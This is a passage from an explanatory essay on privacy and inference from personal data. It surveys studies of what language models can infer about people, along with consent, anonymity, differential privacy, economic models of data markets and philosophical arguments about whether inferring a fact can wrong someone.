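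The researchers also interviewed 27 experienced internet users and ran three focus groups. Most participants were women, and all were under 40. Several members of one group had independently written the word "powerless" in their notes. Participants became vague when the researchers pressed them about what harm they feared, and mentioned identity theft or irritating advertisements. A 22-year-old man thought he was "better off not knowing about it in the first place". Andrejevic suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that they were vague because nobody can name the dangers of patterns that nobody has found. The interviews fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that participants had never noticed any harm. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an applicant turned down for a job over their choice of browser would not know the reason.

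The sociologist Sami Coll studied shop loyalty cards and described how the company can observe its customers, while they generally do not know how, why or from where it collects data about them. Coll (2012), in *The social dynamics of secrecy*, found that customers could underestimate or overestimate what the company knew. Customers who rang a call centre for a copy of a lost warranty had assumed it knew more than it did, and were annoyed that, to protect their privacy, it had not kept details of their recent purchases.

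Coll explained such mistakes with an idea from Georg Simmel, a German sociologist writing in the 1900s. People decide what to reveal by sizing up the person in front of them, without much thought. This works badly with institutions, because people see the clerk but not the database. Coll described a middle-aged woman who disliked telling a young man at the service desk her date of birth. She was bothered by his age, not by what the company's marketing department might do with the date.

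In *The Ethical Imperative to Identify and Address Data and Information Asymmetries*, Stefaan Verhulst of the GovLab, a research centre on governance, distinguished three kinds of asymmetry. In data asymmetries, some parties have access to data and others do not. In information asymmetries, parties have the same access but differ in their ability to use the data. In intelligence asymmetries, some parties can understand the algorithms behind automated decisions, such as those on loans and parole, and others cannot. His "information asymmetry" is narrower than the term as defined above. His parties are also more varied, since a government may lack data that private firms hold, and citizens may lack data that their government hoards.

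| Account | What one side lacks | Kind of fact | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrejevic | Databases, processing power and any way to anticipate the findings | Patterns, and the decisions that follow | Lack of means and unforeseeability |
| Coll | Sight of how, why and from where a company collects | Data held, and their use | Scale, and no visible person to judge |
| Verhulst: data | Access | Data held | Holders keep data to themselves |
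| Verhulst: information | Skill, money and staff | Patterns | Lack of means |
| Verhulst: intelligence | Insight into the algorithm | How a conclusion came about | Opacity of the systems |

Verhulst's scheme is the most useful for choosing a remedy, because it separates people who lack data from people who cannot interpret them. But it leaves out time, since all three of his asymmetries could exist between two parties at a single moment. He looks to remedies such as data portability, transparency and better public understanding. Only Andrejevic's account explains why a company could open all its files today and its customers still couldn't predict what it will know about them next year.

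### Can people predict what a model will infer?

Researchers have begun to test whether people can foresee what can be inferred from personal data. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) recruited 240 American adults online. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) They took 32 short texts from a set of artificial online comments. From each text, a language model could infer one of the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues had used. After a practice round, each participant read four texts and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

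The researchers counted a participant as right about a text if they gave one of the top two ratings to the attribute that the model could infer. Participants were right 48 percent of the time, compared with the 40 percent expected from random ratings. They did best with location, which 67 percent spotted, and worst with occupation, which 21 percent spotted. Eight percent were right about all four texts, compared with about 3 percent expected by chance, so a few people had some skill. Fourteen percent were wrong about all four, close to the 13 percent or so expected by chance.

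Forty percent is a slightly arbitrary benchmark, since a person who rated everything "very likely" would score 100 percent. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that gave half the credit for identifying the right attribute and half for ruling out the seven wrong ones. Participants averaged 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers, but a person who called everything unlikely would get 0.50 without reading the texts. By either measure, participants had only a modest ability to tell which inferences were possible.

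The result is more worrying because people who used chatbots daily did no better than people who rarely used them, so they had not learned from regular use what chatbots could infer. The participants were also better educated than the public, as nearly three-quarters had at least a four-year degree.

Other features of the study weaken this finding. The texts were about invented people, and each was only a sentence or two long. Some of the inferences were also odd. For example, the model was supposed to infer from "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" that the writer was single. A participant who failed to predict this misjudged the model but didn't miss any reliable information about the writer. Still, a company could act on the inference, so someone who wanted to avoid the consequences would need to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct inferences.

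The second half of the study tested whether people who know what a model can infer also know the pattern behind the inference. The researchers told participants which attribute the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent this while keeping its meaning. When the researchers ran the inference again, only 28 percent of the rewrites had prevented it. ChatGPT, given the same task in a simple instruction, succeeded with 50 percent.

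Even when they knew what the model had inferred, most people could not tell which words had led to the inference, and many changed the wording without removing the clue. One participant, told that the model could identify a taxi driver, replaced "driving them around" with "gave them rides". Another did better than ChatGPT at rewriting a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT removed the name but kept the famous palace, the monarch and the ornate halls, which were enough to reveal the city. The participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man.

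### What 465 people found out about their phones

People might do better with their own data, which they know more about. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They built an app that asked for access to a phone's photos, location, contacts and calendar, as many social media apps do, and 465 American adults installed it. The app sent the data to two language models, which drafted inferences about sensitive matters such as health, politics and relationships. A further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. Participants rated these, then saw the reasons the model gave for each.

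The researchers kept the system small. It uploaded ten photos per person and only the phone's current location, and it had to finish within about three minutes. Both models were open ones from 2024, well behind the best available by the time of publication. A large advertising company could do much more.

Participants rated 49 percent of the inferences accurate, 17 percent somewhat accurate, and 31 percent somewhat or extremely inaccurate, and the rest neither. These ratings are better evidence of accuracy than the agreement between a model and careful readers in the study by Staab and colleagues, because the participants knew the truth. But the ratings are inflated, partly because about a quarter of the inferences used a phrase like "you or someone close to you", which is much easier to get right than a claim about one person. Some outputs were also not inferences, such as an insurance policy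 number the model read off a photographed card.

Radway and colleagues compared their result with the accuracy of data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal profiles. An earlier study had found that the brokers were right about sex and age bracket 24 percent of the time. The comparison is weak because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everybody, whereas the app could choose what to say about each person.

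The most common mistake, a third of the total, was a wrong assumption about income. The model sometimes assumed that a resident earned the neighbourhood average. That error was especially likely in this sample, because 29 percent of the participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8 percent of the public. Inference from a neighbourhood sometimes worked, as when the model correctly identified one user as a Latter-day Saint because many church members lived nearby. Another 19 percent of the mistakes involved outdated information, such as an interest the person had since given up, and 12 percent attached a true fact to the wrong person. The model inferred that one participant owned or rode a horse, but the rider in the photo was the participant's daughter. Advertisers might not mind that error, since the family still buys horse supplies.

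Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be with giving a social media company each of four kinds of data. Their comfort fell for all four. For a participant with average ratings of the inferences, the odds of giving a more comfortable answer rather than a less comfortable one fell by about 68 percent for photos, 56 percent for the calendar, 52 percent for location and 40 percent for contacts (converted from the reported log-odds). The drop was smallest for contacts, partly because people were already reluctant to share them.

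At the end, 52 percent of participants said they would behave differently and 28 percent said they would not. Explaining their answers, about 22 percent said they now understood better what their own data contained, while 14 percent mentioned what others could infer from it. The larger group had learned about data they already held, since people forget which screenshots they have kept and how they labelled their contacts.

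The study measured stated comfort a few minutes after a vivid experience, and no comparison group answered the same questions without it. Participants also knew that the researchers cared about privacy, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About half of those eligible declined to take part or never confirmed, and the most cautious people may have been among them. It is unknown whether anyone later refused an app its permissions. But the change was large and appeared for every kind of data, and people would probably not have revised their answers so much if they had already foreseen the inferences. Thirteen participants, however, became more willing to share.

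Participants were comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate inferences but only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy in itself did not upset them. Those who disliked an accurate inference mostly said that its subject was sensitive. One participant objected to an overestimate of their income because the tax authority or a burglar might believe it, while another was happy for people to think they earned more.

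### Would it help to show people, or to give them the tools?

If people change their minds when they see the inferences, as these results suggest, an optimistic response is to show them the inferences. Tene and Polonetsky (2012) proposed access, portability and greater transparency. Radway and colleagues want permission requests to state what an app could infer, and phones to warn their owners when new photos are revealing. The case for this approach has become stronger since 2014, when Andrejevic assumed that individuals could never match the data holders' means of analysis. A person can now give a language model ten years of their own posts and ask what a stranger would conclude.

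How much access to one's records helps depends on which of the four kinds of fact a person lacks. Access shows what data the holder has and makes secret databases harder to maintain, but it reveals little about patterns. Mittelstadt and Floridi compared people who receive their raw data to patients, who usually cannot interpret their own X-rays, and noted that such data can be useless or misleading without an expert to explain them.

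People with their own copy of the tools can find only patterns that rest on general knowledge, such as the link between hook turns and Melbourne. Pole identified his 25 products from Target's own sales data, so an outsider would have to guess at them, even with the best language model. The results may also become outdated, because a better model may infer more from the same posts next year. Uploading ten years of posts to a chatbot to learn what they reveal also gives them to one more data holder. Running the model on the phone itself, as Radway and colleagues suggest for warnings about new photos, avoids that problem.

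Giving people equal tools does not protect them equally, either. Strangers can use the same agent that tells people what others could discover about them. If everyone could infer everything about everyone else, they would all have the same information but hardly any privacy. People also can't easily act on a warning, as the 28 percent success rate for rewrites indicates. Coll later argued that official ideas of privacy create "subjects of privacy" who are supposed to take care of it themselves. Giving everyone an inference tool would add to that responsibility.

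Showing people a data holder's actual conclusions would do more than any of this, because they would learn what the holder has inferred as well as what could be inferred. Radway's participants saw such conclusions, but they got them from researchers who wanted them to know. A commercial holder has reasons to hide its conclusions, as Target's disguised coupons illustrate, and people can make it disclose them only where they have a legal right of access.

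Even parties with far more power than an individual cannot see what the holder then does with a conclusion. Google requires the developers of apps in its store to declare what data they collect, how they use it and whether they share it. It reviews the declarations, but relies on developers to describe truthfully what happens on their servers. Apple also requires such a statement and has no way to check it.

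## What consent, anonymity and limits on sharing can and cannot do

Consent, anonymity and limits on sharing each block some ways of reaching a conclusion about a person. The third step of the big-data argument, which holds that they do not govern what others can infer, is therefore only partly right. None of them blocks the method Target used, in which a company learns a pattern from customers who told it something and applies that pattern, within its own records, to customers who did not.

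### Consent as a task for each person

Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, named the usual legal approach to privacy "privacy self-management". The law gives people rights over their data and expects them to weigh the costs and benefits whenever someone wants to collect, use or disclose it. Their consent then makes almost any practice legitimate.

Consent comes in two main legal forms. In the United States, a company typically posts a notice and treats people as having agreed if they keep using the service or don't opt out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a positive act, such as ticking a box. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argued that both fail. Inaction doesn't show agreement, and hardly anyone reads the notices. Ticking a box is better evidence of a decision, but people deal with thousands of organisations, and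 the GDPR requires consent for each kind of processing. People tire of the requests and stop considering them.

Even patient people decide about one disclosure at a time, while the harm builds up across all of them. Solove argued that privacy harms should be assessed cumulatively. Ten clues that each reveal very little can together make it almost certain that someone has a rare illness. That person may have given up each clue in return for a discount, and each decision may have been reasonable at the time.

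### What a notice cannot contain

One of Barocas and Nissenbaum's two objections to privacy notices is the "transparency paradox". A short, plain notice omits details that matter to the decision to consent, but a notice that included them would overwhelm even an expert. In online advertising, for instance, networks keep adding partners and new ways of combining data. This objection depends on how much people can absorb, so technology could weaken it. A language model can already read a long notice for someone and answer questions about it.

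The second objection is that a notice given at the start cannot list what later analyses will reveal, however carefully people read it. An electricity company that installs smart meters can explain that it will measure usage closely, look for patterns and use them to allocate supply and send targeted offers. Customers can consent to that. But the company may later try to work out how many people live at an address, which appliances they own, and when they sleep or go on holiday. It may also add weather data or work with other firms.

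The company could tell customers that it may infer anything it can. That notice would be short, accurate and easy to understand, but it would give people nothing to base a choice on. People sometimes reasonably accept open-ended risks, as when they agree to surgery without knowing everything the surgeon will find. Barocas and Nissenbaum explained the difference using the work of the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who regard consent as a limited waiver of rights that a person otherwise keeps. Someone who joins a drug trial agrees to take one medicine and no others. Professional duties and law cover everything the consent form leaves out, so it can be brief and describe only departures from what the patient would normally expect.

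On this account, consent to data analysis is weak because companies have few underlying duties about inference. With so few duties, a consent form would have to list everything the company may and may not do, and no form can do that.

### The tyranny of the minority

Barocas and Nissenbaum argued that consent would fail even if everyone read and understood every notice, because of a problem they called the tyranny of the minority. Once a few people disclose a trait, others can infer it about everyone who shares the easily observed traits that go with it.

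In the earlier example of an illness that affects 2 percent of people, a shop can learn from volunteers that 80 percent of ill customers buy a certain product and that few healthy ones do. It can then flag a customer who buys the product as possibly ill, even if she has refused to say anything about her health.

The shop needs only about 700 ill volunteers to estimate the 80 percent figure to within about three percentage points, and that number hardly changes whether it has 100,000 customers or 100 million. Barocas and Nissenbaum cited a 2010 study of social networks by Alan Mislove and colleagues, who could infer several attributes across a network when as few as 20 percent of users revealed theirs. Barocas and Nissenbaum added that the threshold depends on getting a representative sample. Once a company has one, it has no reason to spend money on getting anyone else's consent.

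However, volunteers may not be representative, just as the women in Target's gift registry may not have been, and the rule may fail for people who guard their privacy. The shop also needs data about the customer herself. If she pays cash and uses no loyalty card, it cannot connect her purchases to her, and its estimate stays at 2 percent. Consent therefore protects her better if it covers the ordinary data used to infer the sensitive fact, not just the fact itself.

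Refusing to share data can itself reveal something about a person. If ill people refuse a loyalty card twice as often as healthy people, a refusal roughly doubles the estimated probability that someone is ill. The effect is small when many people refuse for many reasons, and larger when only people with something to hide refuse.

### What one person's data reveal about another

Economists call a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders a negative externality. Data can impose such a cost whenever people resemble one another. Take a trait that varies among people with a variance of 1, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. An analyst who knows nothing about Ben can do no better than guess the average, and the squared error will average 1. Now Ben's sister Ada reveals her own value, and the analyst knows that the correlation between the two is 0.8. The best guess for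 Ben becomes 0.8 times Ada's distance from the mean, and the variance that remains is:

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, has fallen from 1 to 0.6, although Ben has shared nothing.

A correlation of 0.8 is high. The heights of full siblings correlate at about 0.5, which would leave a variance of 0.75. A correlation of 0.2 would leave 0.96. Even data from a hundred people who correlate at 0.2 with Ben and with each other would leave a variance of about 0.81, because the data mostly repeat what the whole group has in common. To learn more, an analyst needs information about Ben himself.

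### Why data become cheap

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, studied how this affects a market in which a platform buys its users' data with money or a free service. They began with two users whose data are almost perfectly correlated. Once the first has sold her data, the platform knows nearly everything about the second, who may as well sell for next to nothing. The same is true in reverse, so the first cannot charge much either. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing, however much the users care about privacy.

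In Acemoglu and colleagues' full model, a user's data measure the trait with some random error, so Ada's data leave 0.68 of the variance in Ben's trait instead of 0.36. The platform values each unit of variance it removes at 1, and each user puts their own value on keeping that unit private. If both users' values are above 1, they lose more from a sale than the platform gains, and the data should stay private. The table applies the model's formulas to two users who both value a unit of privacy at 1.5.

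| For each user | Unrelated users | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the user accepts if the other sells | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Value to the platform of what it learns if both sell | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Does the platform buy? | No | Yes, from both |
| User's loss of privacy, in money | 0 | 0.89 |
| User's result after payment | 0 | −0.48 |

When the users are unrelated, each wants 0.75 for data worth 0.50 to the platform, so neither sells. When they are correlated, each has already lost privacy worth 0.48 through the other's sale. Selling their own data takes away only a further 0.41, so the platform need only pay 0.41. It gains about 0.18 per user, while each user ends up 0.48 worse off.

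This result depends on what users expect of each other. At a price of 0.41, both users refusing would also be stable, because someone who expects the other to refuse would lose 0.75 by selling. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about the outcome it prefers. Users who could agree to refuse together would avoid this result, but a user acting alone cannot.

Coordination does not help when people value privacy differently. If Ada values hers at only half of what the platform will pay, she will sell whatever Ben does, and her price will not reflect his loss of privacy. The economists proved that the market is efficient when nobody who values privacy highly has data correlated with anyone else's. The market is inefficient if some of those people have data correlated with that of people who care little about privacy, and value their own privacy enough. In one example with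 two communities of ten people, even small correlations between the communities made the losses exceed the gains, so closing the market would have left people better off on balance. Competition between platforms did not solve the problem and could make it worse.

The model is also relevant to a common argument that people can't care much about privacy because they give it up for so little. *Can we have too much data*, a VoxEU summary by the same economists, replies that a low price may only show that other people have already revealed most of what the seller could hide. A low price is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about privacy, but this doesn't show that they value it highly, since some may sell their data cheaply because they don't mind.

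The model describes incentives and does not estimate how large the effect is in any real market. The effect can also reverse. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) identifies cases in which too little data is shared. If people's tastes are unrelated but their data contain the same error, an analyst can remove the error by comparing many people. Consumers can then gain from sharing, yet no intermediary can profit by collecting the data. Medical research is often closer to this case than targeted advertising is, because pooled records help people whom no firm has a reason to pay.

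Acemoglu and colleagues proposed that an intermediary receive Ada's data first and remove any information correlated with people who are not sharing theirs, such as the part that reflects her demographic group. Anonymising her data would not do this, because it hides Ada's identity but keeps what her data reveal about Ben. However, the intermediary would often remove the information that makes the data useful. A researcher studying how a disease affects women over 60, for example, needs to know what those women have in common. VoxEU presented the scheme as a suggestion and noted that people would also have to trust the intermediary.

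### Profiles of people who never joined

A shadow profile is information that a service can assemble about someone who has never used it. It usually comes from members' address books. When a member lets a social network search her contacts for friends, the network also receives the details of contacts who are not members.

Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, used confirmed friendships between members of a social network, together with the members' e-mail contacts outside it, to predict whether two non-members who both knew the same member also knew each other. They could identify a substantial proportion of these relationships, even on conservative assumptions about how many people belonged to the network and how many disclosed their contacts.

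David Garcia's *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017) used surviving data from Friendster, a defunct social network, to reconstruct its growth. Garcia found that members' profiles and contact lists could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside the network. The predictions improved as the network grew and as members disclosed more of their contacts, and the two factors multiplied each other's effect. A simple count suggests why. If someone has 100 friends, of whom 10 percent have joined and 10 percent of those upload their contacts, one friend's uploaded list includes that person. If both figures rise to 50 percent, 25 friends' lists do.

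Garcia measured what a social network could have predicted about non-members, but did not show that Friendster made such predictions. The possibility is enough to raise a problem for consent, because a non-member has no account or settings, and no notice to read, and so cannot manage a profile that depends entirely on what friends did.

### Reached without a name

Anonymity is supposed to make consent unnecessary by cutting the link between a record and a person, but that link is hard to cut. In a linkage attack, someone matches an anonymous data set with another that contains names. In a town of 10,000 people whose birthdays fall evenly over 80 years, about 84 percent of residents would be the only person of their sex born on their exact date of birth. Anyone with a register of residents that gives sex and date of birth could therefore identify most of them in a medical file that lists the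 same details. One defence, k-anonymity, makes details such as date of birth less precise until each record matches at least k − 1 others. Even then, an attacker who narrows a neighbour down to five records learns the diagnosis if all five have the same one.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argued that people value anonymity because it protects them from being reached, meaning that nobody can knock on their door, call their phone, threaten them or hold them to account. Even if nobody could ever trace a record to a name, a company with a persistent code for a customer could still reach her in the ways that matter to its business. It could recognise her when she returns and change the prices, offers and jobs it shows her. Barocas and Nissenbaum quoted an executive, whose company wanted only people's attributes, describing the attraction of his business as "we don't know who you are".

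Institutions wanted names because a name lets them connect one database with another, and any other unique identifier does the same. The US social security number is an example. The government issued it to run its own welfare programmes, other large institutions adopted it because people had already memorised it, and it became sensitive because so many records depended on it.

Removing names still protects people against some dangers. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum acknowledged that it makes it harder for someone to turn up at a person's door with a folder of embarrassing facts. It also makes a stolen or leaked file less useful. It therefore protects people mainly against outsiders, and does little about how the organisation holding the file treats them.

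A company can treat people unequally even if its data is anonymous and it keeps its promises about how the data will be used. In *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, Dwork and Mulligan pointed out that whether a company got permission for its data has no bearing on whether its classifications disadvantage people. They also noted that some privacy measures can make discrimination harder to detect. An auditor usually needs to know who is a woman or belongs to a racial minority to find out whether a system treats those groups worse, and rules that keep such data out of the system also keep it from the auditor.

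### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who wrote that article with the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan, had earlier helped to develop a much stricter technical protection. Differential privacy, which Dwork set out in a 2006 paper, is a property of the procedure that turns data into published results. The procedure, M, must involve some randomness. Take any two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

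Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the protection is. With an ε of 0.1, including a particular person can make any result at most about 10.5 percent likelier, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. The same limit applies to leaving that person out. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn almost nothing about whether that person's record was included.

Differential privacy protects against attacks that ordinary anonymity does not. In a differencing attack, someone asks how many of a firm's employees have a certain illness, then asks the same about all employees except the one born on a particular day. If both answers are exact, the difference between them shows whether that employee has the illness. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to each answer to hide one person's contribution, and the total ε for all the answers limits how much an attacker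 can learn by asking repeatedly.

The standard example of what differential privacy does not prevent is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows one of the participants smokes raises his premium because of the finding. The study would have produced the same result without his data, so under the definition his privacy is intact. Dwork and other researchers chose this boundary deliberately, because a method that also hid the link between smoking and cancer would make the study pointless.

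The same holds for the clue used earlier. Among 10,000 people, 650 show it, of whom 160 are ill and 490 are healthy. A shop can publish these two counts with an ε of 0.1 by adding random noise to each, typically about 10 people. A reader would calculate that 23 percent of people with the clue are ill if the published counts were 150 and 500, or 26 percent if they were 170 and 480, compared with the exact figure of 25 percent. The noise hides whether any one person took part but barely changes what a stranger can conclude about a customer who shows the clue, even one who was never in the data.

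In this form, differential privacy also leaves the shop with the exact records. A stronger form adds the noise before the data leave the person. Each respondent tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the respondent tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes will say yes three times in four, and people whose true answer is no will say yes one time in four. A single yes is therefore weak evidence, since it is only three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes. If 30 percent of the population would truthfully say yes, about 40 percent of answers will be yes, and the shop can work back to the 30 percent without ever holding a reliable record of anyone.

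### What restricted sharing still prevents

Limits on sharing prevent organizations from combining their clues about a person. Suppose a pharmacy holds one of the two independent clues from the illness example and a supermarket holds the other, both about the same customer. Each can put her probability of illness at 25 percent. If either passes its records to the other, the recipient can put it at 84 percent. Confidentiality law also protects facts that nobody needs to infer, such as the diagnosis in a doctor's file, which matters because disclosing a confirmed diagnosis can do more damage than a good guess.

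The Cambridge Analytica affair began with a failure to limit sharing. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook app advertised as a personality test. The app collected their data and that of their friends, who had not installed it. It passed the data, which should never have left Facebook, to a UK company that used it to infer people's characteristics for political advertising. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* calculated, from the number of friends Facebook users had, that this many installations should have exposed about 68 million US profiles, close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported. A rule that let an app read only its own users' data would have prevented almost all of this exposure.

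Rules on sharing personal data do not cover sharing patterns. Target could have sold its list of 25 products to another retailer without sharing any customer records, and the buyer could have used it to score its own shoppers. Language models have widened this gap because they contain many general patterns that anyone can apply.

Some harms to outsiders begin with a disclosure, and a limit on sharing could help prevent them. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that sells information about its customers to sellers, who use it to set prices for other people, including people who have never dealt with the firm. Most earlier models looked at the harm that arises when a platform acquires data, whereas here the harm arises when the firm sells data it already holds. The firm has no occasion to ask the people harmed for consent, because they are not its customers,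 but a limit on the sale would protect them without their having to do anything.

### Consent to kinds of conclusion

Solove thinks abolishing consent would be a mistake too. Some people want to trade their data for discounts or to have an app track them, and a government that decided every case in advance would deny them that choice. He called this the "consent dilemma". His answer is "murky consent", which would give a company only a weak, revocable licence. The company would have to obtain agreement properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. A regulator could treat the consent as invalid if the company failed in these duties.

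Susser (2019) argued in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that privacy notices are valuable even if consent frameworks are not. One reason is that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, treats a broken promise in a privacy notice as a deceptive trade practice, so a notice can bind a company even if no customer has read it.

Another proposal is tiered consent, which medical researchers use for stored tissue samples and health records. A person chooses how widely their samples or records may be used, for example in this study only, in any study of the same disease, or in any medical research. They may also be asked whether the material can be shared with companies and whether researchers can contact them about new findings.

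Tiered consent weakens the objection that nobody can describe future findings, because people can often foresee the kind of finding without foreseeing the pattern behind it. Before Andrew Pole found the connection, Target could not have warned shoppers that buying unscented lotion might suggest pregnancy. But it could have asked whether it might use their purchases to estimate anything about their health or family, and they could have answered without knowing which purchases would be revealing.

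Refusing a kind of conclusion also protects a person against the tyranny of the minority, provided that the company respects the refusal. Consent to a kind of conclusion is in effect a limit on use, because it controls whether the company applies a pattern to her, while consent to collection controls only what she contributes to the pattern. The shop may have learned from 700 volunteers how ill people shop, but it would not score a customer who had said no.

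Tiered consent depends on categories that a company can interpret to suit itself. A firm not allowed to predict pregnancy could instead predict which customers will soon buy nappies, and would get largely the same list. Customers would have no way to check whether the company had scored them. Tiered consent also does not protect people who are never asked, such as the friends in an uploaded address book.

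## Whether drawing an inference can wrong someone

Suppose that a shop concludes from a customer's purchases that she is ill, tells nobody, never acts on the conclusion and deletes it a week later. If the shop has wronged her, it did so by drawing the inference. In its strongest form, the fourth step of the big-data argument holds that finding something out about people can wrong them whether or not anyone uses the result or passes it on. Hardly anyone doubts that a company can wrong people by acting on what it has inferred, but philosophers disagree about this stronger claim. The answer affects what control of use should cover. If an inference can be wrong in itself, a company may have a duty not to run certain analyses at all. Otherwise, its duties begin when it uses an inference to make a decision or tells someone about it.

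### Privacy as control and as freedom from access

Most philosophers and legal theorists accept that people have a moral right to privacy, but as Rickless observed in *The Right to Privacy Unveiled* (2007), they disagree about what it is a right to. One of the two main accounts explains privacy as control over information about oneself, and the other explains it as freedom from other people's access to that information.

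In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin stated the control account of privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. The philosopher Andrei Marmor gave the right to privacy a narrower basis in 2015. He argued that it protects people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves, so that they can show different sides of themselves to different people. He limited this to reasonable control because nobody can fully control how others see them, and nobody should have too much control over it.

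On the access account, a person has privacy about a fact as long as others do not know it. In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the best-known objection to the control account. If a neighbour invents an X-ray device that sees through walls, you lose control over who can look at you at home, but the neighbour violates your right to privacy only by pointing the device at your house. Thomson thought the right to privacy was a cluster of other rights, such as property rights and rights over one's own person.

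Thomson and Marmor agree that someone violates the right to privacy by how they find a fact out, for instance by spying, and not simply by knowing it. This makes inference a difficult case. In *Get to Know Me* (2016), Pan imagined a viewer who gives Netflix her film ratings, from which an algorithm predicts that she is probably gay. The control account gives no clear answer, because she controlled what she shared but not what Netflix inferred. On the access account, she has less privacy if Netflix now knows her orientation. But people also lose privacy when they confide in a friend, and the friend does nothing wrong by listening. Both accounts need a further principle about which ways of finding out violate the right.

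### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, proposed the Inference Principle, under which anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy.

In his first example, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures. Tom is a doctor and knows that people are on dialysis only if their kidneys don't work properly. Smith doesn't know this and would rather Tom didn't find out about his kidneys. Tom draws the obvious conclusion. The argument that he does nothing wrong has four premises:

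1. Tom learned of the dialysis legitimately, because Smith chose to tell him.
2. Tom learned what dialysis implies legitimately, from a medical textbook.
3. Putting the two together by correct reasoning is a legitimate step.
4. Whatever arises from a legitimate situation by legitimate steps is itself legitimate.

The fourth premise resembles Robert Nozick's theory of just holdings, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick held that a distribution of goods is just, however unequal, if it arose from a just distribution by just steps. Mainz likewise wants inferred information judged by how it came about, whatever the person concerned would prefer.

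Mainz also borrows Nozick's reply to a standard objection, that much property has changed hands by theft or force. Nozick granted that someone should put such wrongs right. Mainz grants that companies have obtained much of their data improperly, and his principle does not protect what they infer from it. He thinks his theory is safer than Nozick's in one respect, because very unequal holdings of information do not strike people as unjust in the way that very unequal wealth does. That is doubtful, since Andrejevic's "big data divide" was a complaint about unequal holdings of information.

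The second example is closer to commercial practice. Jones often bores his neighbour Tim with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases and finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. His computer then calculates that Jones probably does. Jones hides his politics and had no idea that anyone could infer them from his truck. Mainz thinks Tim is as innocent as Tom, even though a computer made the inference and the conclusion is only probable.

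In a footnote, Mainz considered a case in which Tom asked about the dialysis in order to learn about the kidneys, knowing that Smith did not see the connection and would object. Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the principle would not apply. This exception could cover much commercial inference. The chatbot that Staab and colleagues instructed to steer a friendly conversation towards revealing remarks is a clear case. A company that collects harmless-looking data in order to infer something its customers would object to is in a similar position.

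The third premise is the weakest. In Nozick's theory the owner of a good agrees to each transfer, whereas Smith agreed only to tell Tom about the dialysis. Mainz argued that a person who gives up privacy over some information also gives up privacy over whatever follows from it. But nothing about kidneys follows from what Smith said until Tom adds what he read in the textbook, and in the truck case nothing follows with certainty even then. The premise therefore depends on Thomson's claim that knowing something violates no right, and on the related view that thinking is not the kind of act that can violate rights.

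### Whether people can give up a right by accident

Rumbold and Wilson (2018) used a UK case to reach the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*. In 2014 the Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a web app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone followed by a Twitter user who signed up, and alerted that user if someone seemed distressed or suicidal. It did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently took the app offline nine days after launch.

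Rumbold and Wilson argued that people can waive a right, releasing others from the duties that go with it, only if they intend to. Someone who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. Similarly, a person who tweets intends to publish the words, but usually not what a program can deduce from them about her state of mind, so she keeps her right over the deduction.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To encourage others to donate DNA to research, she posts her own genetic code online under her name, unaware that it reveals the disorder. Brian, a researcher, deduces from the code that she has it and tells the newspapers. Most people would say that he wrongs her, but he also publishes the fact, so the case does not show that the deduction alone was wrong. Rumbold and Wilson therefore added a case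 without publication, in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells. They were "ready to bite the bullet" and say that Holmes infringes her right if he knows she is hiding something and makes an effort to deduce it.

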